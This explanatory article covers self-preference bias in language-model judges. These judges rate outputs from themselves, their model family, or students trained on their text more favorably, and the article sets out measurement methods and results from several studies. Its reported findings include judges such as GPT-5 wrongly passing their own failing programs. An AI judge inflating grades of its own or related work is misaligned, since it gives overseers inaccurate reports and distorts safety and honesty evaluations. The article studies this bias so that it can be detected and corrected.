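# Self-preference bias when language-model judges grade outputs from their own model family

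## What happens when a model grades text from its own family?

Self-preference bias is a language model's tendency to rate its own writing higher than its quality warrants. The bias matters because researchers and companies now routinely use language models as "judges" to grade output that no simple program can mark, such as chat answers or medical advice. Many judges also favor text by other models from the same developer, and there is some evidence that judges favor models trained on the judges' own writing.

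Self-preference can distort an experiment on honesty. Suppose a research group asks Anthropic's Claude to write several thousand conversations in which an assistant admits its mistakes and refuses to deceive. The group then fine-tunes one copy of Alibaba's small Qwen model on these conversations and another on ordinary chat. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new, smaller set of texts.) Claude next writes 100 test questions that make lying convenient and marks each model's answers honest or dishonest. It marks 70 answers honest for the copy trained on its conversations and 50 for the copy trained on ordinary chat.

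Every training example was Claude's prose, so the Qwen model may have picked up Claude's way of apologizing and hedging along with the honesty, or instead of it. If a Claude judge rewards that style, some of the 20 points gained for honesty come from the judge's preference, and the two totals aren't enough to tell how many.

The numbers here are made up, but researchers run similar experiments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes nearly the same training step, in which Qwen models learn from honest replies written by Claude, with a generic chat dataset for comparison. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write and filter the training texts for several small open models. In one of their test suites, Claude Sonnet 5 ran the tests and Opus 5 judged them.

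### The parts of such an experiment

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a line of descent, such as the Claude, GPT, Gemma or Qwen models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) count Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B as relatives, but add that most models are probably related to some degree, even across families, because developers train on similar data or on each other's outputs. They leave open how to measure how closely models are related.

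The generator is the model that writes the training examples (Claude, above), and the student is the model that learns from them (Qwen). The two can also belong to one family, as when Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Claude models on conversations that Claude had written and rewritten (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). The control is the comparison model that did not receive the training under study.

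How to interpret the difference between the two models depends on the control. In the honesty example, the control was trained on ordinary chat, so it lacked both the student's honesty training and its exposure to Claude's style. Lowet and Kurzeja used a closer comparison. They trained their control on documents that the same Claude pipeline had generated from a handbook on careful work, which contained no values, so both models picked up some of Claude's register and format. A control's training can also affect the trait being measured. In *Censored LLMs*, generic chat data alone produced high honesty scores.

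A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as admitting mistakes. One honest answer is weak evidence of a disposition, so experimenters measure how often the behavior occurs across many situations. Disposition transfer is the change in that rate in new situations after training on examples of the disposition. In the honesty example, the measured transfer is 70% minus 50%, or 20 percentage points. The new situations can differ greatly from the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, then tested models that faced a dilemma themselves while using software tools.

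Inflation is the part of the measured transfer that comes from the judge rather than the student's behavior. Suppose the measured transfer is 20 points, but careful human readers would have found 62 honest answers from the student and 50 from the control. The human readers' difference is 12 points, so the other 8 are inflation.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. The prompt takes one of three common forms.

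In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a prompt for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and later work followed its design. Under its instructions, the judge must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a short explanation, and end with a fixed code for "A", "B" or "tie". The judge must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Pairwise comparison detects small differences well, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

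In single-answer scoring, the judge receives a question and only one answer, and returns a number, from 1 to 10 in the version by Zheng and colleagues. This takes less computation than comparing answers in pairs, but the scores can drift when the experimenter changes the judge, and two answers of slightly different quality may get the same score. Studies of dispositions often use a cutoff to turn scores into a rate. Anthropic's testing tool Bloom, for instance, reports the share of test conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of a behavior. A cutoff can magnify a small bias. If many answers would otherwise score 6, a judge that adds one point for a familiar style raises all of them to the cutoff.

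With a rubric, the judge receives an answer and a list of criteria and returns yes or no for each. A program could check some criteria, such as "no commas", while others call for judgment. Some are negative, so a "yes" lowers the score. For the honesty test, the criteria might include whether the reply states that the earlier claim was false and whether it shifts the blame to the user. The score is the fraction of criteria met, or a weighted version of it. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even on criteria that a program can verify, though it was markedly worse in pairwise comparison.

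### What self-preference is not

A judge can give its own text high marks for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. Four of these reasons come up often.

General leniency is the simplest alternative explanation when a judge overrates its own answers. If a judge grades 100 answers from each of several models, all of which fail some criterion, and wrongly passes 30 from every model, it is lenient. If it wrongly passes 30 of its own but only 20 from every other model, it shows self-preference. Pombal and colleagues measure this by dividing the rate at which a judge overrates itself by the rate at which it overrates models from other families. The lenient judge would score 1 and the self-preferring judge 1.5. In a training experiment, general leniency does limited harm because it raises the scores of both the student and the control, and subtracting one from the other largely removes the effect.

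A judge that prefers its own answers may also be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the example of a strong model comparing its answers with those of a much weaker one. If the strong model's answers are always better, it should prefer them every time, and a 100% win rate is not a sign of bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this legitimate self-preference. They call self-preference harmful when a judge prefers its own answer even though it is objectively worse. They could separate the two because they used mathematics, factual questions and code, which have answer keys.

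A low win rate can also hide self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, Qwen's answers ranked first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but the Qwen judge still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Detecting this preference requires comparing how different judges rank the same answers.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the answer in a particular position, usually the first. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer as the more detailed. When the researchers swapped the order, it preferred Vicuna's for the same reason, even though the prompt had told it to disregard order. If an experimenter always puts the judge's own answer first, position bias looks exactly like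 self-preference. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

Judges still show position bias. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four open model families and found that swapping the order of the answers flipped 55.4% of verdicts. Dropping pairwise comparison does not fully solve the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges using a rubric favor score options at certain positions in the list, and that the order of the criteria also changes the scores.

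Some judges also favor longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the list. One answer explained the central dogma of molecular biology (DNA to RNA to protein), and its padded version listed transcription and translation twice without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both preferred the padded version, while GPT-4 identified the repetition and chose the shorter one. Across all 23 answers, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

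Newer judges differ in their preference for answer length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges, including a Llama model, preferred longer answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. In training experiments, a student can learn answer length from the model that generated its examples. If it learns to write long answers from Claude's examples, a Llama judge may score it higher than a Claude judge would. That error would come from length bias rather than family, and switching to a judge from another family could make it worse.

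### Three versions of the bias

In the honesty example, Claude graded answers written by a Qwen model, so self-preference in the strict sense, where a judge favors its own outputs, cannot explain an inflated result.

Family preference is the same bias applied to outputs from other models in the judge's family. It cannot explain an inflated result in the honesty example either, because the judge is a Claude model and the student is a Qwen model. Awuni and colleagues isolated family preference by never letting a judge grade its own text. They also separated it from preference leakage, which is a judge's bias toward a student trained on data from the judge or a related model. Leakage is the direct concern in the honesty example. If the student were a small Claude model, family preference could add to leakage, although the control would then also be a Claude model and would benefit from the same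 family preference.

Many papers treat these effects as one. Pombal and colleagues, for example, describe self-preference as a judge favoring its own outputs, those of its family, or those of models trained on data it generated. Grouping them is reasonable when ranking chatbots, where the only concern is whether the ranking is fair. A training experiment needs to separate them, because evidence that a judge favors its own text does not show that it favors a student from another family that has learned to write somewhat like it.

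### An early observation, and why judges stayed

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of the problem in 2023. They had six models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students. They compared each model's win rate (its share of comparisons won, excluding ties) under human and machine judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. They called the possible effect "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology.

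*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) did not claim to establish that judges favor their own answers. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, the judges that did also favored some other models, and the data were limited. The paper explained that a controlled test was hard to build because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defined self-preference as a model rating its own text above others' when human annotators judge the quality equal.

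The same 2023 study did much to popularize language-model judges. Human grading is slow and expensive, while a judge can mark thousands of answers and explain each grade. Anthropic reports that four test suites for model behavior, covering 16 models, took only a few days to design and produce with Bloom. Judges in the 2023 study also agreed with people fairly well. Where neither side called a tie, GPT-4 matched human labelers 85% of the time, and two humans matched each other 81% of the time. With ties included, both figures fall to around 65%.

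How far that reassurance applies is debatable. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement about helpfulness and acknowledged that they had largely neglected honesty and harmlessness, which disposition experiments usually study. Agreement also depends on how close the answers are. On the harder comparisons of Awuni and colleagues, the judges matched the human consensus 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict. High average agreement can also hide bias, since a judge that is right in 85% of cases may still make most of its mistakes in favor of one student.

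### Two open questions

Judge bias could account for very little of a measured disposition transfer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared a Claude judge with a GPT judge on students trained on smaller and larger amounts of Claude-written data, and found no sign that the Claude judge favored students trained on more of it. Other researchers still consider the bias a risk. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) lists as a limitation that Claude models wrote the data, judged during training and scored most of the tests, but reports that its main findings held under other judges.

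A mixed-judge panel combines verdicts from several model families, so judges from the generator's family no longer decide alone. This should help if only one family has the bias. But if judges from other families reward the same polished, apologetic manner, they will make the same mistake as Claude. The experimenter can't rule this out from the panel's agreement alone, and so also needs an anchor, which is a measure of the same answers that uses no language-model judge, such as human labels or a check by a program.

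## How can bias be told apart from better quality?

A judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better, so counting how often it prefers them cannot separate bias from quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues had eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. The more accurate a judge was at a task, the more often it chose its own answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. The strongest judges were usually right when they did so. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own math answer and exactly one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one 96.6% of the time.

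Raw scores mislead in the same way. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200. Every model then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 on average and other models' sets 3.79, the largest gap of any judge. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best, so the gap may only mean that Kimi chose well.

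Counting how often a judge picks its own answers also misses bias in a judge whose answers are poor, such as the Qwen judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. A test for self-preference therefore needs a second source of information about quality, and existing methods differ mainly in where they get it.

### Subtracting a trusted score

The most direct method compares the judge's verdicts with those of a better judge. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the difference between the biased judge and this "gold" judge the DBG score.

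Suppose model A judges its own answer against model B's. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in quality between the two answers, and $b$ the bonus that A gives its own. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning: a difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Averaged over all questions (written $\mathbb{E}$), A's win rate according to A itself, its win rate according to an unbiased judge, and the DBG score are

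$$w_A = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta + b)], \qquad w^* = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta)], \qquad \text{DBG} = w_A - w^*.$$

A positive score means that the judge gives its own outputs more wins than the gold verdicts do. Chen, Wang and colleagues took the gold verdicts from a vote among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which belongs to a family under test.

A rival model's verdict is no substitute for a gold verdict, because the rival may be biased toward its own answers. In one comparison on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday chat requests, the gold judges gave Qwen2.5-72B a win rate of 54.5% against Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen gave itself 52.3%, and Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. Measured against the gold verdicts, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5 points. Without those verdicts, the 2.3-point gap between the two models' judgments would have suggested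 that Qwen favored itself.

These differences are too small for the gold verdicts to measure reliably. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked the gold judges against human annotators on 100 questions, using answers from two Llama models. The gold judges gave the larger model a win rate of 66% and the humans gave it 63%, an error as large as the biases in the Qwen example. The judges and humans agreed on 74% of individual questions, compared with about 54% if both had picked winners at random at those same overall rates.

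The DBG score also relies on the gold judges' biases being small or cancelling out. Voting reduces the effect of a bias that only one of the three judges has, but not one that all three share. If every gold judge favors confident, well-formatted prose, and the judge under test does too, the subtraction removes the bias that the researcher wants to find.

Comparing DBG scores between judges also requires care, because the effect of a bonus depends on the quality gap between the two answers. A bonus of 0.5 raises a judge's win rate from 50% to 62% when the answers are equally good. When the judge's answer is much better ($\delta = 3$), the same bonus raises it only from 95% to 97%. A strong judge paired with a weak rival can therefore have a DBG score near zero and still be biased.

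### Counting the failures that a judge passes

When a task has an answer key, researchers can detect bias without gold judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues took the questions that the judge had answered incorrectly and the other model correctly, and counted how often the judge still chose its own answer. They call this rate the harmful self-preference propensity. For Qwen2.5-72B on math problems, it was 86%.

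That figure sounds damning, but it has no comparison. Perhaps Qwen would have accepted the same kind of mistake from anyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore turned the rate into a ratio. For judge $J$ and any model $G$, they first compute an overestimation rate:

$$O(J,G) = \frac{\text{criteria that } G \text{ failed and } J \text{ marked as passed}}{\text{all criteria that } G \text{ failed}}.$$

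The ratio is then

$$\text{harmful self-preference ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is no more lenient toward its own outputs than toward those of models outside its family. To measure family preference, Pombal and colleagues replace the numerator with the judge's average rate for the other models in its family. They exclude those models from the denominator in both versions, because including them would make a judge that favors its whole family appear less biased toward itself.

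The ratio can be very large when the judge is accurate. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where tests decide whether code works, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It also graded 97% of all criteria correctly, so it rarely passed anyone's failures, and the ratio's denominator, the rate at which it passed other models' failures, was tiny. Suppose one judge passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models', for a ratio of 20, while another passes 60% and 40%, for a ratio of 1.5. The second judge distorts scores more, because it passes its own failures 20 percentage points more often than other models', compared with 9.5 for the first. A ratio can show that favoritism exists, but the effect on a measured honesty rate depends on the difference between the two pass rates.

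A high ratio could also occur because a good model makes subtle mistakes. If GPT-5's few failing programs contain bugs that any judge would miss, GPT-5 will pass its own failures more often than a weak model's obvious ones. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them and recomputed the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed at about 14 in the two hardest groups. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. Grading difficulty therefore explains little of GPT-5's result but may explain a good part of gpt-oss-120B's.

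Even this check is incomplete, because a mistake can be harder for one judge to spot than for others. A model that misreads a task will write the wrong program and then approve it because of the same misreading. It might approve another model's program with the same flaw just as readily.

The other limitation is that this method needs an answer key, which most questions about honesty or kindness lack. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges instead of an answer key. They note that self-preference looks smaller than it is because the five included some of the judges being tested.

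### Keeping the answers and changing the judge

A third approach needs neither a gold judge nor an answer key. The researcher has several judges grade the same answers and looks for one that favors its own family unusually strongly. Awuni and colleagues developed this method for pairwise comparison and showed that a similar-looking calculation can easily go wrong.

The study covers four families of openly downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. It started with 200 prompts from three chat benchmarks and dropped six because at least one model's answer was unusable. For each of the remaining 194 prompts, four judges each compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, which makes 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If changing the order reversed a judge's verdict, the two scores average to 0.5.

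The results form a table with one row per judge and one column per family whose answers were judged. Each cell, $P(j,c)$, is the average support that judge $j$ gave family $c$. Each comparison is worth one point, so each judge's row sums to 2.00 whatever the judge prefers.

The obvious way to look for bias is to read along a row and ask whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen more than it supports the other families. It gave Qwen 0.620, which leaves 1.380 for the other three, or 0.460 each. The row-wise score is

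$$0.620 - \frac{1.380}{3} = 0.160.$$

For the Yi judge, which gave Yi 0.497, the same calculation gives

$$0.497 - \frac{1.503}{3} = -0.004.$$

The Qwen and Yi judges favor their own families by the same amount when their scores are compared with the other judges' scores for the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, which is 0.076 more than the other judges' average of 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, which is also 0.076 more than the other judges' average of 0.421. Without this comparison, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi perfectly fair, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers higher than Yi's.

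| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Row-wise score | Column-wise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |

(Llama's column-wise score differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

A little algebra shows what went wrong. Awuni and colleagues write each cell as

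$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is the general strength of family $c$ and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that judge $j$ in particular gives it. The strengths add up to zero across families, and the extras add up to zero along every row and every column. For a family $f$, the two scores then work out as

$$\text{row-wise} = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}), \qquad \text{column-wise} = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}.$$

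The row-wise score still includes the family's strength, which adds 0.084 to Qwen's score and subtracts 0.080 from Yi's, enough to hide Yi's bias completely. Across the four families, row-wise scores correlate at 0.95 with overall strength estimated from the same panel's verdicts.

The factor of 4/3 appears because support is zero-sum. A Llama judge that favors Llama must give less support to other families, including Qwen. In the model, Qwen's 0.076 consists of 0.057 of extra support from the Qwen judge and 0.019 that the other judges withheld. The column-wise score therefore measures a gap between judges and somewhat overstates the extra support any one judge gives its own family.

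The four column-wise scores range from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and are all statistically significant. The overall figure is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Part of this family preference is associated with how predictable the text is to the judge.

Awuni and colleagues also checked their result against human judgments. Three researchers labeled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Awuni and colleagues dropped one labeler under rules fixed in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. They then estimated the effect of shared model family on 248 of those pairs, with and without controlling for the human verdict. If judges had favored answers from their own family because those answers were better, controlling for the human verdict should have shrunk the effect. It barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382 on the log-odds scale. However, the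 two labelers disagreed on a third of the pairs, so the human labels are noisy and could miss small differences in quality.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The main run used compressed versions of the models. A rerun with smaller, uncompressed judges gave almost the same overall figure, 6.6 points, but the separate Qwen and Llama results were no longer significant. Across 72 ways of handling ties and choosing prompts and judge sizes, the estimate was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the estimate from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

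Position bias probably makes the main estimate too low. More than half of the pairs got contradictory verdicts when the two outputs were swapped, and these count as ties, which add nothing to the estimate. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the estimate was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as a corrected estimate, because dropping the inconsistent pairs also changes the mix of judges. Qwen has many more consistent pairs than Gemma.

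All four families in the study date from 2024. It includes no closed models such as Claude or GPT, and no mathematics or code. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* applies the same idea to newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question. The study's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the ranks that a single answer received, with 1 the best:

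$$\text{Answer Rank Bias} = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from the answer's author}.$$

If the other seven judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2 positions. The bias averaged 1.22 positions, and all eight judges favored their own answers. This measures a model's preference for its own answers, not for those of its family. However, one of the other seven judges always belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the answer, so if models also favor their family's answers, the true self-preference is somewhat higher.

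Like the DBG score, comparing judges in this way treats a preference that all the judges share as quality. If all four judges in the panel study liked Qwen's formatting equally, every cell in the Qwen column would rise by the same amount and the column-wise score would stay the same. In the honesty experiment, the method could detect a Claude judge that rewards Claude's way of apologizing more than other judges do, but not a preference for it that every judge shares equally.

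### Checking whether the judge was only guessing

A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones will sometimes pick its own bad answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compares this to an exam, where a student who can't solve a problem is also likely to struggle to choose between two written solutions. Measures of harmful self-preference use questions that the judge answered wrongly, so they select questions that it finds hard.

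The paper's remedy, the evaluator quality baseline, swaps the judge's losing answer for another model's losing answer to the same question. Both are compared with the same reference answer, which is better than either. Let $p_{\text{own}}$ be the probability with which the judge picks its own answer over the reference, and $p_{\text{other}}$ the probability with which it picks the other model's answer over the reference. The quantity of interest is

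$$\text{excess} = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}},$$

averaged over all questions on which both answers lose. If several other models also lost, the method averages over them. Only the first term involves the judge's own work, so a judge that guesses should score about zero.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found a DBG score of 41.7 points on AlpacaEval for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest Qwen model, which looks like extreme self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reuses their answers and gold verdicts. When the model's own answer was the worse one, it gave that answer a 49.8% chance of being better, compared with 50.0% when the worse answer came from another model. The judge was almost guessing at random. Random guessing awards any model half of all comparisons, so if the model deserved to win only 8% of them, guessing alone would produce a DBG score of 42.

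In a training experiment, a judge that guesses gives the student and the control similar honesty rates, which makes disposition transfer look smaller than it is, while a judge that favors the student's style makes it look larger. A researcher who mistakes guessing for bias will therefore correct the result in the wrong direction.

The paper reproduces four earlier studies of self-preference, using 37,448 evaluation pairs from nine datasets. The abstract and the introduction describe its summary figure, 89.6%, differently. According to the abstract, 51% of earlier findings remain significant and cover 89.6% of the total self-preference, which suggests that most of the bias survived. According to the introduction, the judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference, which would leave about a tenth of it.

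The results agree with the introduction. The main results table lists how far the measured bias fell for each combination of judge and dataset once the baseline was subtracted. The average fall is 89.6% over the 50 combinations outside news summarization and 93.5% over all 54. The paper's conclusion likewise gives 10.4% as the part that exceeds the baseline. The abstract's other figure is the number of tests that still show significant self-preference, which is 28 of the 54 combinations, or about half.

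The 90% fall is an average, and results varied widely between judges. Some fell by more than 100%, because the judge favored other models' losing answers over its own, and these pull the average up. Several judges kept much more than a tenth of their bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance of being right, and 23.3 points of that remained after the swap. For Qwen2.5-72B, 19.3 of 62.0 points remained. On AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B kept 22.9 of 43.5 points. Harmful self-preference had seemed widespread, but after the correction it is concentrated in certain judges and tasks.

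The comparison is fair only if the two losing answers are about equally bad, and the paper offers some evidence that they are. The judges' overall win rates correlate closely (0.85) with those of the models that replaced them. The conclusions were also the same when the paper used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer, or only models of similar overall accuracy. This also addresses the worry that a judge may repeat the misreading behind its own answer, at least on questions with definite answers.

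On subjective tasks the match is weaker, because one answer can lose narrowly and another badly. This may be true of the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored other models' losing summaries over their own by about 18 to 23 points. For GPT-4, the replacements included DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both newer than GPT-4, and their losing summaries may have been better. GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, so if it favors its own model family, a GPT-4 summary would have had to be especially poor to lose. In either case, the negative scores would not show that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

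The test also lacks statistical power on tasks where strong judges rarely fail. Qwen2.5-7B still showed a bias of 9.4 points on math problems, but the result is based on only 29 questions and narrowly misses significance. Only 20 questions were available for Qwen2.5-72B. Some of the 26 combinations that lost significance may still involve bias, with too few failures to detect it.

### When judges differ in how well they judge

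Guessing can also distort the column-wise score. A judge that guessed would give every family 0.5. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497, while the other judges gave it 0.421, so a Yi judge that guessed would produce the same lift of nearly 8 points. With a strong family, a judge's skill can have the same effect. If the Qwen judge is better than the others at spotting good answers, it will give Qwen's good answers more support, which will also look like favoritism. This is plausible because Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that perform a task well also tend to judge it well.

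None of the controls that Awuni and colleagues describe removes this problem, because they give quality the same weight for every judge. But guessing cannot explain the whole difference in Gemma's scores. The other judges gave Gemma 0.459 and the Gemma judge gave it 0.543, while guessing would have raised the score to 0.5 at most.

The story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty. They fitted a regression that allows for how strict each judge is and how good each set of elements is, then estimates what is left when a judge scores its own work:

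$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot [\text{own set}] + \text{judge} + \text{selecting model} + \text{set} + \text{error}.$$

With all ten judges, the self-preference term $\beta_S$ was 0.18 points on the 7-point scale and significant. But two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave almost every set one of two neighboring scores. Without them, the term fell to 0.003. A judge that gives all work the same score will overrate its own work whenever that work is below average, and the regression counted this as self-preference. The experiment involved no model-written prose, so it can't show whether the judges would favor their own style.

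A regression can handle such judges if it estimates how strongly each one responds to quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do this with human scores. Leaving out a term for the aspect of quality under assessment, their model for the score that judge $j$ gives an answer is

$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \cdot [\text{own answer}] + \lambda_{F(j)} \cdot [\text{relative's answer}] + \text{error}.$$

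Here $S$ is the human score, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency. The slope $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge follows human opinion, and is near zero for a judge that guesses. The term $\gamma_j$ is self-preference, and $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is family preference. In the paper's illustration, a judge has a slope of 0.8, a self-preference of 0.25 and no other adjustments. It scores another model's answer of human-rated quality 0.5 at 0.40, and its own answer of the same quality at 0.65.

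This method takes a lot of human work. Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained raters score each one on every quality that applied. Even then, errors in the human scores can make a judge appear more biased than it is. If the judge's own answers are better in a way that the judge detects but the raters miss, the regression attributes the difference to self-preference.

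The regression also assumes that people and judges otherwise have the same preferences. A judge that scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long ones, will appear to favor itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues added answer length to the regression to test for this, and their estimates hardly changed. A preference for a certain way of hedging or apologizing would be harder to rule out, because researchers would first need a way to measure it.

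## How large is the bias, and when is it absent or reversed?

Self-preference varies so much between tasks that no single figure describes its size. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passes failing programs more often when it wrote them than when other models did, but by the same comparison it appears slightly stricter with its own medical answers.

The broadest measurements come from Pombal and colleagues, who tested 12 judges from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. Each model answered three sets of tasks, then graded all the models' answers against yes-or-no criteria. Programs can check the criteria in two of the sets, IFEval and a sample of LiveCodeBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The LiveCodeBench sample has 177 programming problems, and each hidden test of a program counts as one criterion. The third set, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations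 and about 48,600 human-written criteria, many of which require judgment.

### Code

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges wrongly passed their own failures significantly more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures (128 of 337) and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 20.

GPT-5 is still 97% accurate when judging its own programs because they rarely fail. Those programs failed 337 tests, about 6% of the tests they took. The 128 failures that GPT-5 wrongly marked as passes are less than 0.2% of the roughly 70,000 verdicts it gave on all 12 models, so they barely affect its overall accuracy.

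The rarity of these failures also limits the damage to GPT-5's score. Extra leniency can only raise a model's score on tests that the model fails, so the effect is roughly

$$\text{points added} = (\text{own failures passed} - \text{others' failures passed}) \times \text{share of own tests failed}.$$

This gives about 2 points for GPT-5. Llama 4 Scout has a ratio of only 1.2, but its programs fail half their tests, so its extra leniency adds almost 6 points.

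| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Share of own tests failed | Points added to own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 6% | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 10% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 32% | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 15% | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 18% | 2.8 |
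| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 36% | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 | 50% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 16% | −0.2 |

GPT-5 ranks first among the judges by ratio, with Llama 4 Maverick near the bottom, but Maverick ranks first by the effect on the judges' own scores. The ranking by effect matters more for an honesty experiment, where a student may fail a large share of the questions.

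GPT-5 may be lenient toward its own programs partly because their mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by difficulty and also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. Each comparison uses fewer than 250 tests and has a wide margin of error, but even 5.5 is far from 1, the ratio expected if GPT-5 treated both models' programs equally. The control is imperfect because two programs can fail the same test due to different bugs, one obvious and one subtle.

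Judges are also more lenient toward other models from their own family. GPT-5 wrongly passed gpt-oss-120B's failures about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. gpt-oss-120B wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 9 times as often as those of unrelated models, and its own failures 6 times as often. A simple preference for its own work wouldn't make gpt-oss-120B more lenient toward GPT-5 than toward itself. A likelier explanation is that GPT-5's few remaining bugs are hard to find, perhaps especially for a model with similar training.

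### Simple instructions, and the format of the question

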